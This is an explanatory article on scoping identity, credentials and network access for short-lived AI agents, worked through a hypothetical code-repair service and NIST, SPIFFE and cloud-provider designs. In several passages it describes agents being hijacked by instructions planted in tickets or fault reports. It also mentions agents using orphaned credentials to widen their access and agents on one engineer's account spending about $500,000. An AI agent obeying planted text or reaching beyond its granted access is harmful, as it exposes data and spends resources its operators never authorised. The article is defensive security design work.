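# Scoping tool and network access for dynamically created AI agents

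## Why network addresses do not identify short-lived agents

An AI agent is a running copy of a program built around a language model. A person gives it a task in ordinary words, and the model works on the task by calling tools in a loop, as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines the practice. The agent calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next tool. A tool is anything through which the agent acts on other systems, such as a web browser, a mail search, a database query or a command line.

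An agent type defines the model, instructions and software that its agents start with. Hundreds of agents of one type may run at once, and many organisations start an agent for a single task and delete it minutes later. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that such short-lived agents are already common and that not everyone who runs them gives them equally short-lived credentials and permissions.

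Any system that an agent calls must establish who is making the request (authentication) and what that party may do (authorisation). Both depend on an identity, the name by which the system recognises the agent. Two old security rules govern what access to give. Least privilege means that an agent gets only the access its task needs. Default deny means that the system refuses every request that no rule explicitly allows, so a missing rule causes a failed task rather than unintended access.

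Many networks still identify a sender by its network address, which works badly for a program that runs for ten minutes.

### What a firewall rule checks

A network uses IP addresses, which are numbers, to deliver data to machines. Every packet of data carries the sender's and recipient's addresses, along with port numbers that distinguish the services on one machine. A firewall on the path compares these numbers with a list of rules and passes or drops the packet, without any information about the program that sent it or why.

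*A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2023) gives a typical rule that allows 10.100.2.3/30 to reach 10.1.2.3/30 on port 15443. The "/30" means that each side of the rule covers a block of four adjacent addresses.

Address rules take more work to maintain in Kubernetes, a system for running packaged programs across many machines. Its smallest unit is the pod, which often holds one agent, and each pod has its own address. Cilium's *Identity-Based*, a documentation page for Kubernetes networking software, describes a case in which front-end pods may connect to back-end pods. Every machine that hosts a back-end pod needs a filter that, for example, accepts traffic to 10.1.1.2 only from 10.1.2.2, 10.1.2.3 and 20.4.9.1. Whenever a front-end pod starts or stops, all of those machines need a new list, which in a large installation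 can mean updating thousands of machines several times a second. The page promotes Cilium's alternative and may emphasize the burden for that reason, but the mechanism it describes is real.

*Secure IP Address Allocation at Cloud Scale* (Pauley, Domico and colleagues, 2025) calls an address used to grant access a "security principal", because whoever controls the address gets the access. Addresses exist to route traffic, which works the same if a different program answers at that address an hour later. Routing and granting access rarely conflict on a server that keeps its address for years.

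### A code-repair service

Suppose a company uses agents to repair faults in its software. It starts 1,200 agents an hour and each runs for 10 minutes, so 200 are running on average. There are three types of agent: readers study a fault report and the code around it, fixers write and test a repair, and publishers submit the finished repair to the code repository. All of them need the model endpoint, where an outside supplier runs the language model. Fixers also need a package registry, an outside store of software libraries. The company owns the repository and the ticket database, which holds the fault reports.

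| Agent type | Started per hour | Alive on average | Destinations | Address rules live | Address rules added per hour | Group rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 600 | 100 | model endpoint, repository, ticket database | 300 | 1,800 | 3 |
| Fixer | 480 | 80 | model endpoint, repository, package registry | 240 | 1,440 | 3 |
| Publisher | 120 | 20 | model endpoint, repository | 40 | 240 | 2 |
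| Total | 1,200 | 200 | | 580 | 3,480 | 8 |

With one address rule for each pair of agent and destination, 580 rules are live at any moment. Every hour the company adds 3,480 rules and removes the same number. That is nearly two changes a second, not counting the copies that have to go to several machines.

The company can instead write rules for groups of agents that receive the same access. For example, readers may reach the ticket database, and fixers may reach the registry. These three agent types need eight rules no matter how the company groups them, and those rules stay the same whether 20 or 20,000 agents are running.

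The comparison slightly understates what address rules can do, because a firewall also accepts ranges. The company could reserve one block of addresses for readers, one for fixers and one for publishers. It would then need only eight address rules, and a reader that took over another reader's address would not get the wrong access. Chandramouli and Butcher describe this practice, in which a company divides its network into segments and puts programs with similar security needs in the same one. They see two difficulties with it. The company has to map its security groups onto network segments, which is the harder part, and keep that map current as programs change location. Each block in effect serves as a group name, which applies to any pod with an address in the block and is lost as soon as a device along the way rewrites the address.

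### Reuse, sharing and movement

Suppose the company has no such blocks and all its agents draw on one pool of 256 addresses. At 1,200 agents an hour, each address goes to a new agent about 4.7 times an hour. On average, 56 addresses are free and 20 agents start every minute, so an address stays unused for an average of 2.8 minutes between agents. If the network picks free addresses at random, it reassigns about one in six within 30 seconds of release.

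The pool size is realistic, but it serves more agents than usual. By default, Google's Kubernetes service gives each machine 256 addresses for at most 110 pods so that addresses are reused less often, according to Google Cloud's *Configure maximum Pods per node*. Those defaults would spread the 200 agents over two machines with 512 addresses in total. The larger pool would slow reuse, but each address would still change hands about 2.3 times an hour.

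Errors then occur when the firewall's rules are out of date. If a new rule arrives late, the firewall blocks an agent that is allowed to connect, and the task fails. If an old rule remains in place, the next agent to receive the address also gets access that nobody meant to give it. Half of all new agents are readers, so an address that a reader gives up goes to a fixer or a publisher half the time, and that agent can open the ticket database until the old rule is removed. In *Could network cache-based identity be mistaken?*, Sun and Kohavi (2022) produced this kind of error in a small test cluster, where a new pod was mistaken for the previous holder of its address. The error occurred only after they staged an outage, and their company offers a rival approach.

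Address reuse has caused problems on a far larger scale in public clouds, mostly by sending data to the wrong recipient. For *Measuring and Mitigating the Risk of IP Reuse on Public Clouds* (2022), researchers rented over 3 million servers from Amazon over 101 days in 2021 and received 1.5 million different addresses, 56% of the pool available in the region they used. While listening on those addresses, they received over 5 million cloud messages, many containing financial transactions, locations or personal details, because other people's systems were still sending to addresses whose earlier holders had left. Amazon planned countermeasures in response, so these figures are historical.

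A leftover firewall rule is harder to exploit in a public cloud than inside the code-repair service. Pauley and colleagues describe an attack in which a customer gives up an address and a stranger receives it, along with any access the old rule still permits, but they note that nobody has yet observed it in practice. The stranger would have to get the right address by chance and then work out what it can reach. Both steps are easier inside the code-repair service, because the next agent routinely gets the address and the company has only a few destinations to try. However, that agent is the company's own and usually has no reason to try them.

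Resting periods help, but they require more addresses. Amazon waits 30 minutes before reassigning an address, according to Pauley and colleagues. If the code-repair service did the same, each agent would tie up an address for 40 minutes, and the company would need at least 800 addresses to keep 200 agents running.

Sharing an address causes a different problem, which a resting period does not solve. Under network address translation, a gateway replaces the sender's private address with one of its own in every outgoing packet, and keeps a table so that it can return the replies. The receiving site receives only the gateway's address. Pods on Google's service can leave the cluster under the address of the machine they run on, according to Google Cloud's *Running out of IP addresses for your Kubernetes Pods?*, and some rival designs translate all traffic leaving a cluster, even to a neighbouring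 cluster of the same company. If all 200 agents go out through one gateway, the package registry cannot distinguish the 80 fixers, who need it, from the 120 readers and publishers, who don't, so any rule that separates them has to act before the translation.

Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, measured how much internet traffic comes from addresses shared by many users. They took hourly request counts from a large content delivery network, which stores copies of websites close to their visitors, and looked for addresses whose traffic rises and falls smoothly over the day, as the combined traffic of many people does. In their trials on ordinary home connections, this pattern appeared consistently once they combined the traffic of about 75 subscribers. Fewer than 2% of active addresses passed the test, but they carried over 40%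 of the traffic. Most of that traffic came from internet providers with human customers, and 14% came from cloud providers, largely through proxy services, which relay other people's requests. The method would probably miss a fleet of agents that works evenly day and night, so little can be concluded about agents from these figures. They do show that a site can affect many users when it blocks or slows down a single address. If one fixer sends the registry too many requests and the registry blocks the gateway, all 80 fixers lose access to the registry.

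Addresses also become unreliable when programs move. Companies often shift running software between machines to keep it available or make it faster, and the address usually changes with the machine. An agent that lasts ten minutes will seldom run long enough to be moved, but the services it connects to will. Each of the 200 live agents has a rule that names the repository's address, so if the repository moves, all 200 rules are wrong at once.

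### NIST's two tiers of policy

Chandramouli and Butcher wrote NIST SP 800-207A for companies whose software consists of many small services spread over their own data centres and several clouds. They start from zero trust, the principle that a program should not be trusted merely because it is inside the company network, since an attacker may be inside too. On that basis, they separate two kinds of rule.

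Network-tier policies use addresses, ranges and ports to set which parts of a network may exchange traffic. The firewall rule with the two "/30" blocks is an example. Identity-tier policies set what a service or user may reach, and each service proves its name with a cryptographic credential. In the sample identity-tier policy, Service 1 may call Service 2 on port 443 only with GET, the web command for fetching something, and at the path "/public".

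The repository shows why the code-repair service needs the second kind. Readers fetch code from the repository and publishers change it, but both connect to the same address on the same port, so they look alike on the network. A rule must name the caller and cover the content of the request to tell them apart.

Chandramouli and Butcher argue in the guideline that network rules alone fail for most of the reasons above. Address translation, proxies and moving programs hide the caller's address from the service it calls, and firewall rules need constant changes to keep up. They add that people find such rules hard to read and therefore hard to correct, because a reader has to piece together subnets and ports to check a rule that could be written as "the front end may call the back end". They consider network policies that select pods by identity, such as Cilium's, a strong improvement on older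 address rules, but find that these policies typically cannot evaluate individual requests.

Their reasons for keeping the network tier are more practical. Some regulations and standards, such as the one for payment cards, still require network controls. Service names often belong to one domain, which makes it hard to apply the same policy in a company's own data centre and in several clouds, though a common naming scheme makes this easier. A request's source and destination are also useful evidence of risk. They would therefore keep both tiers, but reduce the network tier to a few stable rules, such as allowing traffic only between a set of gateways, and move the detail to the identity tier. If someone overlooks a device and leaves a path open, the identity check can still stop the call. They argue this from the design and report no measurements, but keeping both tiers adds little work.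 The code-repair service would need a handful of lasting firewall rules in addition to the eight group rules.

### Calls that nobody can list in advance

All of this assumes that somebody can list which calls to allow. Chandramouli and Butcher derive the list from the structure of the application (its front end may call its back end) or from a business transaction (order processing may call shipping). They acknowledge that organisations often don't know every legitimate call in their own systems, so they suggest watching the traffic to identify "requests made today" and writing rules that permit those requests. This is sensible for an ordinary service, because its code largely determines which requests it will make in future.

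Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the developer of a phone app builds it for a fixed set of jobs and declares the permissions it needs, which an inspector can check against the code. An agent has no such code, and the right permissions are unknown until someone states the task. In their example, a user tells an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing code, that the work is finished. The agent should be able only to open that issue and write in its comment box. Then the user asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent no longer needs to write, but it may find that issue 745 depends on another issue and reasonably decide to read that one as well. Text that an attacker has planted on the page can divert the agent in much the same way.

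NIST treats the matter as open. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft released for comment, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege for an agent when "its required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed". They also ask how systems of agents differ from the small services that SP 800-207A covers. According to the later NIST post, agents can "unpredictably seek, probe, and execute multiple paths" to a goal. Such an agent is more likely than an ordinary program to come across a leftover rule for its address.

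Watching traffic still has some use. The code-repair service creates 1,200 agents an hour, so a day's record covers 28,800 runs, and a destination that never appears in it probably needs no rule. But the record also includes calls that agents tried and didn't need, and it may lack a call needed to repair a future fault.

The two-tier model therefore fits the needs of a type of agent but not those of an individual agent. The people who define the reader type know that it will need the model endpoint, the repository and the ticket database, so they can write the eight rules before any agent starts. They cannot know which ticket or files a given reader will need. A reader working on one fault gets access to the whole ticket database under its group rule, which is more than least privilege allows.

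## Choosing the groups and identities that receive access

The code-repair company can write its eight group rules before any agent starts, but each system that applies them must still use the identity an agent presents to determine whether the agent is a reader, a fixer or a publisher. The company decides what each identity represents, which could be an agent type, a wider group, a task, a single agent, or an agent together with the person it serves.

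Besides the number of rules, the choice affects how well a company can respond if an attacker hijacks an agent, for instance with instructions planted in a fault report. The company then needs to find out which agent was hijacked, how much it could reach, and whether it can be cut off without stopping the others.

### What one identity can stand for

Network rules cannot separate fetching code from changing it, so suppose the service distinguishes five rights: calling the model, fetching code, reading tickets, downloading packages and submitting a change. Every agent needs the first two. Readers also need to read tickets, fixers to download packages and publishers to submit changes. Each of the three types therefore needs three rights, so the company writes nine grants. There were only eight network rules because a publisher's two repository rights, fetching code and submitting a change,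 shared one rule.

Suppose also that every reader takes up a new fault, and that of the 600 faults an hour, 480 go on to a fixer and 120 reach a publisher. Only one agent works on a fault at a time.

| One identity stands for | Grants to write | Name in the log | Rights of a hijacked reader | Agents cut off by revoking the identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole service, as one group | 5, once | service | all 5 | 200 |
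| An agent type | 9, once | type | 3 | 100 |
| A task (one fault) | 3,000 an hour | fault | all 5 | 1 |
| A single agent | 3,600 an hour | agent | 3 | 1 |
| An agent with its user | 3,600 an hour | agent and user | those of the 3 that the user also holds | 1 |
| A single agent within a group | 9, once | agent and type | 3 | 1 |

If all agents of a type share one identity, the rules are few and stable, but a log entry for "reader" could refer to any of about 100 agents. The company can stop a misbehaving reader by deleting its pod. But if an attacker has copied the reader's credential (the certificate or token that proves its identity), the copy still works from elsewhere, and the company would have to cancel the credential that all the readers share.

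A task identity groups all work on one fault under one name, which makes a bad repair easier to reconstruct. But the reader, the fixer and the publisher use that identity in turn, so the reader would be able to submit code even though it spends its time on text that outsiders may have written. The company could change the identity's rights at each handover, but it would then effectively be managing each agent's access individually.

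*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys systems designed to grant rights automatically for each task, including MiniScope, which selects permissions that cover the plan an agent proposes. Zhou and Zhang note that how well role selection works depends on how finely the roles are divided. If the smallest available role gives access to the whole ticket database, selecting a role for each task cannot limit an agent to the tickets it needs.

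Whether the identity should include a user depends on whom the agent works for. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, separates jobs for the business from tasks for one person. An agent that sorts support tickets works across all customers and belongs to no particular employee, so he would run it under its own identity, with permission to read the queue and change only routing and labels. An agent that changes infrastructure usually works for an engineer, so he would give it its own identity and attach the engineer's to each request. The agent could then do only what both identities are permitted to do. The code-repair agents need no user by his test, since they repair whatever faults arrive.

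Thakker rules out lending the agent a person's login because the agent would inherit everything the person can reach, and its actions would look like the person's own. FedScoop's opinion piece *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* also objects that a log may record that an employee's account opened a system but not whether the employee or an agent did it. In the most expensive agent incident Thakker had seen that year, agents using one engineer's account spent about $500,000 on cloud infrastructure in roughly 36 hours. Separate identities would not have prevented the spending, but they would have let the company cancel the agents' access without cancelling the engineer's.

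### Roles and attributes

Companies mostly grant access to groups in one of two ways. Under role-based access control, an administrator attaches rights to a role and assigns agents to it. An agent may use a right if at least one of its roles includes that right. The code-repair service would have these roles:

- Reader: call the model, fetch code, read tickets
- Fixer: call the model, fetch code, download packages
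- Publisher: call the model, fetch code, submit changes

The program that starts an agent assigns its role. It makes 1,200 assignments an hour, while the nine grants don't change. Anyone can see what a reader may do by looking at three lines.

Roles work poorly for limiting a reader to its own ticket, because the company would need a new role for every fault, which means creating 600 roles an hour.

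Attribute-based access control replaces the fixed list with a condition. Attributes are facts about the agent, the thing it wants to use, the action and the circumstances, and a rule compares them when a request arrives. When the company starts a reader, it could record two attributes, the type "reader" and the number of the assigned ticket. One rule then covers every reader:

*Allow the request if the agent's type is "reader", the action is "read", the object is a ticket, and the ticket's number equals the agent's assigned number.*

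If the database holds 40,000 tickets, a hijacked reader can open all of them under the role but only one under this rule, and the company still writes a single rule. Whatever applies the condition must be able to read the ticket number, so it has to be the database or a component in front of it, not a firewall. The program that starts the agent must also set the attributes, since an agent that could set its own ticket number could read any ticket.

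The rule is too strict when one ticket depends on another, as in the GitLab example of issue 745. The company could extend the rule to allow access to tickets linked to the assigned one. But then anyone who can add a link can widen a reader's access, and on many ticket systems the people who report faults can add links. A safer version would count only links that an employee has made or confirmed.

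Booth and colleagues list Next Generation Access Control, an attribute-based standard, among the candidates for NIST's project on agent identity. The standard represents policies as a single graph of users, objects, attributes and policy classes, and events can trigger changes to the rules. They consider it suitable for agents, but their concept paper reports no trial of it.

Attribute rules are harder to review than roles because what an agent can reach depends on values that change from one agent to the next. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) suggests writing the rules in a language built for formal verification, such as Cedar, so that software can work out everything they permit. SpruceID sells identity software, but any company with more than a handful of conditions will find its rules hard to review. The code-repair service could make review easier by using roles for the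 five kinds of right and an attribute only for the ticket.

### Group rights and individual names

The approach in the last row of the table uses nine lasting grants and allows a single agent to be traced and stopped. Each agent gets a unique name that includes its group, such as "code-repair/reader/5e1c". The rules refer only to the "code-repair/reader" part.

When this agent asks for a ticket, the request goes through an enforcement point, a component that allows or refuses every request. The enforcement point checks the credential that proves the agent's name, then looks for the full name on a list of revoked agents. If the name isn't there, it checks whether the reader group may make the request. It logs the full name either way. To stop this one reader, the company adds "5e1c" to the revoked list, and the other 99 keep working. The company should never reuse that name, or the log would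 cause the same confusion as reused addresses.

Entrust, which sells identity products, gives similar advice in its *Agentic AI Reference Architecture*. It recommends designing a template for each class of agent, with its purpose, permitted scopes and owner, and then giving every running copy a unique identity. It also recommends assigning a business owner and a technical owner whenever an agent identity is created. No person can do that 1,200 times an hour, so for short-lived agents the owners should be listed on the template, and each copy can inherit them.

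The US National Security Agency has advised developers to give each agent its own keys or certificates, keep a registry, and refuse any identity or key outside it, according to *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a post by the software vendor Permit.io. This applies default deny to callers as well as requests. It also brings back some of the turnover that group rules were meant to remove, because a registry of individual agents would gain 1,200 entries an hour and lose as many. But those changes happen in one place, and the program that starts the agents can make them automatically.

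The group's grants, and conditions such as the ticket number, limit the damage a hijacked agent can do. Giving each agent an individual name does not reduce that damage. Reader 5e1c has every right that readers have until somebody notices the hijacking and revokes its access, and its ten minutes may well run out first.

### Fixed or task-dependent identity

In their February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked whether the data that make up an agent's identity should be "ephemeral (e.g. task dependent)" or fixed, and whether to tie identities to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference talk notice, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

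SpruceID proposed separating an agent's identity from its capabilities, meaning what it may do. The identity would be long-lived and bound to the agent's organisation and to the hardware and software it runs on, so that others can hold someone accountable for the agent's actions. The capabilities would last for one task or session. This separation suits the code-repair service, where the reader type lasts for months and the right to open a given ticket should last ten minutes. However, SpruceID also lists authorised capabilities among the data that the identity should contain, which blurs the separation somewhat, because the identity would then change whenever the capabilities did.

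Other respondents favored similar approaches. Aegis Labs (2026) described agents as a third class of actor, alongside people and the service accounts that ordinary programs use, and gave them a durable identity. Project Navi, writing about software development agents, proposed granting capabilities as leases and placing a hardened broker between the untrusted agent and the program that carries out privileged actions. Thornton (2026), in *NIST NCCoE Public Comment*, reported running agents across several machines with an independent identity for each device. That may suit a few agents that stay on the same machines for a long time, but the code-repair agents share machines, so a device identity would not distinguish a reader from a publisher on the same machine.

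Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) instead proposes making the identity itself short-lived. Each agent would get a unique identity bound to verifiable claims, such as a signature of its current code and model. The system would check the identity and claims whenever the agent performs a critical operation, and an agent that someone has altered would fail the check.

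The two proposals differ less than they appear to. An agent that runs for ten minutes can't usefully have a long-lived identity, except as a name in the records, but its type can last, along with the organisation and the people responsible for that type. The code-repair company could keep "code-repair/reader" for years, let the credential for "5e1c" lapse with the agent, and keep the full name in its logs. The Coalition's signature check adds a safeguard that a lasting type name doesn't provide. If a developer replaces the model behind the readers, their behaviour may change while the type's name stays the same. A rule that also requires an approved version would refuse the new readers until somebody has reviewed them.

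NIST has moved towards separating identity from access. Its August post, drawn from the public comments, called for agents to have unique identifiers, credentials and rights, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. NIST found companies and identity vendors agreed on this. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, the NIST centre that runs the project, has also released a summary of the comments on an online resource hub, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies now use for AI.)

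*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and three co-authors, 2026) followed on 27 October. Biometric Update summarises its ten tenets in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Every agent should have an identity that is distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST accepts that current standards and products don't meet all ten tenets, and it plans demonstrations and a practice guide. FedScoop reports that the centre has outlined one demonstration in software development and operations, which is close to the code-repair case.

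In a separate consultation, NIST asked for views on securing AI agents. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that agent identity with narrowly scoped credentials was among the most common requests in the filings.

### How the large cloud providers model agents

Microsoft, Amazon and Google all introduced identity services for agents in 2025. Their original designs distinguish between an agent type and its copies in different ways.

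In Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, a developer creates a blueprint, which corresponds to an agent type, and then creates agent identities from it. Policies set on the blueprint apply to all of its identities. The code-repair company could make three blueprints and either give each reader its own identity or let all readers share one. The credentials belong to the blueprint, and software that holds them can obtain access tokens for any identity made from it. Separate identities help with logging and revocation, but an attacker who steals the reader blueprint's credentials can act as any reader.

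Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Identity registers an agent as a "workload identity". If a company deploys the agent on Amazon's runtime, the service creates one identity for the deployment, and each job runs as a session in its own small virtual machine. The identity therefore identifies the agent type, and the session number distinguishes the copies. A token can also carry the identity of the session's user.

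Google gives an agent deployed on its managed platform its own identity, whereas several deployments might otherwise share one service account. An access rule can name one deployed agent or all the agents in a project. One deployed agent can serve many sessions, so this identity, too, is closer to identifying a type of agent than a single running copy.

On Amazon's and Google's services, then, a company that wants to trace or stop one copy has to make sure the session number reaches its logs and enforcement points. A rule that names only the deployed agent applies equally to all of that agent's sessions.

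### When to split a group

A group must hold every right that any member needs, so each member also receives the rights the others need. Two agents therefore belong in separate groups if sharing one would give either of them a right it never uses. Readers and fixers need separate groups because a shared one would let fixers read tickets and readers download packages, which they never do in their own work.

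If the company put all three types of agent in one group, it would have five grants to maintain, but each agent would use only three of them. Of the 1,000 rights that 200 agents hold at any moment, 400 would be unused. Worse, 180 agents that have no need to change the repository would be able to submit code. Having four fewer grants to maintain does not justify this extra access.

Taken literally, the test would put every agent in its own group, because each reader has the right to open tickets that it never opens. The test works better when applied to kinds of rights, with attributes controlling access to individual tickets. The company also has to know which rights an agent needs when it starts the agent. Suppose a fifth of repairs change only documentation and need no packages. If the reader records this in its findings, the company can start a "documentation fixer" without access to the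 registry. If a fixer discovers it halfway through the repair, the company has already chosen its group. Every split also adds a label for the company to maintain, so the right it removes should matter enough to justify the upkeep.

The company needs a long enough record to conclude that readers never use a right. If one reader run in 10,000 needs a certain right and runs are independent, there is about a 24% chance that none of a day's 14,400 runs will need it. Over a week, the chance falls to about 1 in 24,000. If a right gives access to nothing important, the company can wait for the longer record before removing it. It may prefer not to wait before removing the right to submit code, and to accept an occasional failed task instead.

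Catch-all groups are seldom planned. A developer in a hurry puts a new agent type in an existing group because the group already has the access the agent needs, and the group grows with each exception. NIST describes broad role-based rights as an old problem and attributes it to legacy technology, rights that accumulate over time and poor implementation. AWS argues that excess rights can do more harm when agents hold them because agents act faster and at a larger scale than people. Warning signs include a group name such as "agents" or "default" and an owner who can't say in a sentence what the group's members do.

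Grants can also outlive the agents that needed them. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey covered by Biometric Update's *AI agents are already inside your digital infrastructure*, 82% of organisations had unknown agents on their systems, and many agents kept their permissions after their intended use had ended. Token Security, which sells products for this problem, commissioned the survey, so the percentage deserves some caution. Deleting each agent after ten minutes removes leftover copies, but their groups remain. If the company retires its publishers but keeps their grants, anyone who can start an agent under the old name can submit code.

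Identities that don't distinguish one agent from another become an obvious problem during an investigation. Thakker points out that a proxy, a program that makes requests on the agents' behalf, can make every agent look identical in the logs if it uses one shared credential. He suggests an exercise for security teams in which a support agent reads a ticket with hidden instructions and then leaks other customers' records, a few at a time, over a week. He would ask the team whether they can trace the activity to one agent and stop it without taking down support.

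When agents last only ten minutes, even unique names would not answer his first question. A planted ticket could hijack several readers in turn, and the log would show different agents each doing something slightly odd. The pattern appears only when someone sorts the log by ticket. For each command, Thakker's policy for coding agents records the task that triggered it and the agent's identity, and the code-repair service needs both entries too.

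## Issuing credentials when an agent starts and ending them when it stops

A new reader can't prove that it is "code-repair/reader/5e1c" by sending that name, because any program could send it. It needs a credential, and to get one it must first show who it is. A person would use a password or key received earlier, but a pod that started two seconds ago has received nothing. If another program delivers a secret to the pod, that program needs its own secret to fetch it, and so faces the same problem.

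Many companies settle for long-lived API keys, which are fixed strings that a service accepts as permission to call it. NIST says these keys are often the fastest way to get a trial agent working. However, they tend to end up in configuration files and logs, and a service that receives one can't tell who sent it. A key copied from an agent that ran for only ten minutes would work until somebody replaced it, perhaps months later. NIST also warns that agents may find "orphaned credentials" and use them to gain more access.

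Software can confirm the identity of an agent that holds no secret by checking the platform's records. Kubernetes has a record of every pod it started, and the operating system has a record of every process on the machine.

### How SPIRE identifies a new agent

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for naming workloads and proving those names. A workload is any running software that the infrastructure can identify. A SPIFFE name consists of a trust domain, within which one authority issues all the names, and a path that the company chooses. In "code-repair/reader", the trust domain is "code-repair" and the path is "reader".

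SPIRE is software that implements the standard. A central server signs credentials, and a smaller program runs on every machine. The project calls this program an agent, but it is unrelated to AI, so "node program" is clearer. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* follows one workload on an Amazon server from start to finish, and the code-repair service would go through the same steps.

The first is registration, in which the company tells the server which workloads should receive which names. SPIFFE's *Registering workloads* lists three parts of a registration entry, which for readers could be:

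- Name: code-repair/reader
- Parent: code-repair/machines
- Selectors: Kubernetes namespace "readers" and service account "reader"

The parent determines which machines may hand out the name. Selectors are facts about a workload that SPIRE can check itself, and the workload must match all of them. The selectors here are the pod's namespace (a named division of the cluster) and its service account (the identity under which Kubernetes runs the pod).

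The node program then proves which machine it is on, a step called node attestation. On Amazon's cloud, it gets an identity document from Amazon and passes it to the server, which checks the document with Amazon. In a company's own data centre, the proof may be a key in a security chip or a one-time token from an administrator. The server then gives the node program its own credential and sends it only the entries for that machine. If the company keeps publishers on separate machines, an attacker who takes over a reader machine can't obtain the publisher name there.

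The node program requests certificates for its entries and keeps them in memory. When a reader starts, it connects to the node program through a channel that only programs on the same machine can reach. The node program then identifies the calling process through the operating system and that process's pod through the local Kubernetes component, a step called workload attestation. If the namespace and service account match the entry, the reader receives the certificate and its private key.

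SPIFFE says this local service must not require callers to authenticate themselves or take part in the identity check. The service doesn't rely on what an agent says about itself, so a hijacked reader agent can't get a publisher's credentials by claiming to be a publisher.

Attackers have long made web servers fetch internal addresses for them, and planted text can make an agent with a browsing tool do the same. To protect the local service from this attack, SPIFFE requires a fixed extra field in every request, which an ordinary web fetch doesn't include. The field won't stop a hijacked fixer, which has a command line and can add the field itself.

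According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*, certificates last an hour by default and tokens last five minutes. The node program replaces a certificate halfway through its lifetime and sends the new one over the open connection. With the default setting, a reader agent that runs for ten minutes will usually finish before its certificate is replaced.

### A separate name for each copy

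With the single entry above, all readers on a machine receive the same certificate and key from the node program's memory, so they share one identity. Giving each pod its own name takes one entry per pod, which comes to 1,200 entries an hour.

Software can write these entries. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Controller Manager* describes an add-on that lets the company set a template for names and choose which pods receive them. With the add-on installed, SPIRE can register an entry for each new matching pod, according to the documentation for Istio, a project for managing traffic between services. If the template includes the pod's own name, every reader gets a different identity.

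Individual entries slow the start a little. By default, the server rereads its entries every five seconds, and each node program checks for changes every five seconds. A new reader may therefore wait about ten seconds, during which SPIRE refuses its requests and it must retry. If a node program fails to connect to the server, it waits longer between attempts, up to four minutes by default, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*. Agents that start on that machine in the meantime have no credential for up to 40% of their lifetimes.

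Red Hat, which sells Kubernetes software, demonstrates a different division of work in *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026). Long-running services receive one-hour SPIFFE certificates, while tokens sent with each request name the agent and its user. Red Hat argues that SPIRE suits workloads that are registered when a company deploys them, but would work poorly for individual users, who come and go. It could work poorly for 1,200 agents an hour for the same reason. In this design, the certificate proves which service is calling, but only the token identifies the agent.

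### Kubernetes tokens and cloud federation

A company without SPIRE can use the identity statements that its platform already signs. Kubernetes can give each pod a service-account token that names the pod, its namespace and its service account. Another system can check the token's signature with the cluster's public key. This solves the first-secret problem in the same way, because Kubernetes confirms the identity of a pod that it started itself.

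However, cloud providers want their own credentials, which workloads get through identity federation. A draft from the IETF, an internet standards body, describes the common pattern. The platform checks a workload and issues it a credential, which the workload presents to an identity provider to get access elsewhere.

*Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD* (Avirneni, 2025) gives an example from automated software building. GitHub, a code-hosting site, signs a token that names a job's repository and branch, and the job sends the token to Amazon. The trust policy on an access role there accepts only GitHub tokens for one repository's main branch. If the token matches, Amazon returns a short-lived credential with that role's rights, so nobody has to store an Amazon key at GitHub.

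Avirneni prefers SPIFFE because each platform puts different information in its tokens. GitHub identifies a job by its workflow file and GitLab identifies it by a number, so a company must write separate rules for each, and reorganising a repository can break those rules. He reports no measurements. His design still uses federation. A job sends Amazon a SPIFFE token, and the trust policy names one SPIFFE identity. Microsoft's *Tutorial* covers the equivalent setup for its Entra ID service.

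If all the agents run in one cluster and use one cloud, service-account tokens with federation are probably enough, and the company has one fewer system to maintain. SPIRE is worth maintaining when agents run in several places or when workloads must check one another's certificates directly.

Federation also creates another credential to track. If a reader exchanges its token for a one-hour cloud credential in its ninth minute and is deleted a minute later, the cloud credential remains valid for 59 minutes after the deletion, however short the original token's lifetime.

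### Who may put an agent in a group

SPIRE can confirm that a pod runs under the service account "publisher", but not that the pod is supposed to have that account. Avirneni lists pod labels among the facts that SPIRE can check, and a label is just text that the pod's creator writes. If the program that starts the agents can set any label and service account, whoever controls that program can start a publisher pod, which would receive a genuine certificate, and submit code.

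Red Hat's demonstration guards against part of this, because an agent deployed as "summarizer-everything" has no rights until a policy grants them to that name. But an attacker who can choose any name will choose one that already has rights.

Kubernetes permissions are the simplest restriction. The company can put readers, fixers and publishers in separate namespaces, each with its own starter program. If the readers' starter can create pods only in the "readers" namespace, an attacker who takes it over can't use it to start a publisher. The namespaces have to be separate because a program that can create pods in a namespace can normally use any service account there.

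Admission rules add checks on the pod itself. Kubernetes applies them after it has identified the requester and before it creates the pod. For publishers the rule could be:

*Refuse the pod unless the publisher starter requested it, its service account is "publisher", and its software image is on the approved list.*

An image is the packaged software a pod starts from. Checking the image prevents someone from running their own program under the publisher name, but doesn't always identify the agent type. Red Hat runs one image as both "summarizer-hr" and "summarizer-tech", so the rule has to check the requester as well.

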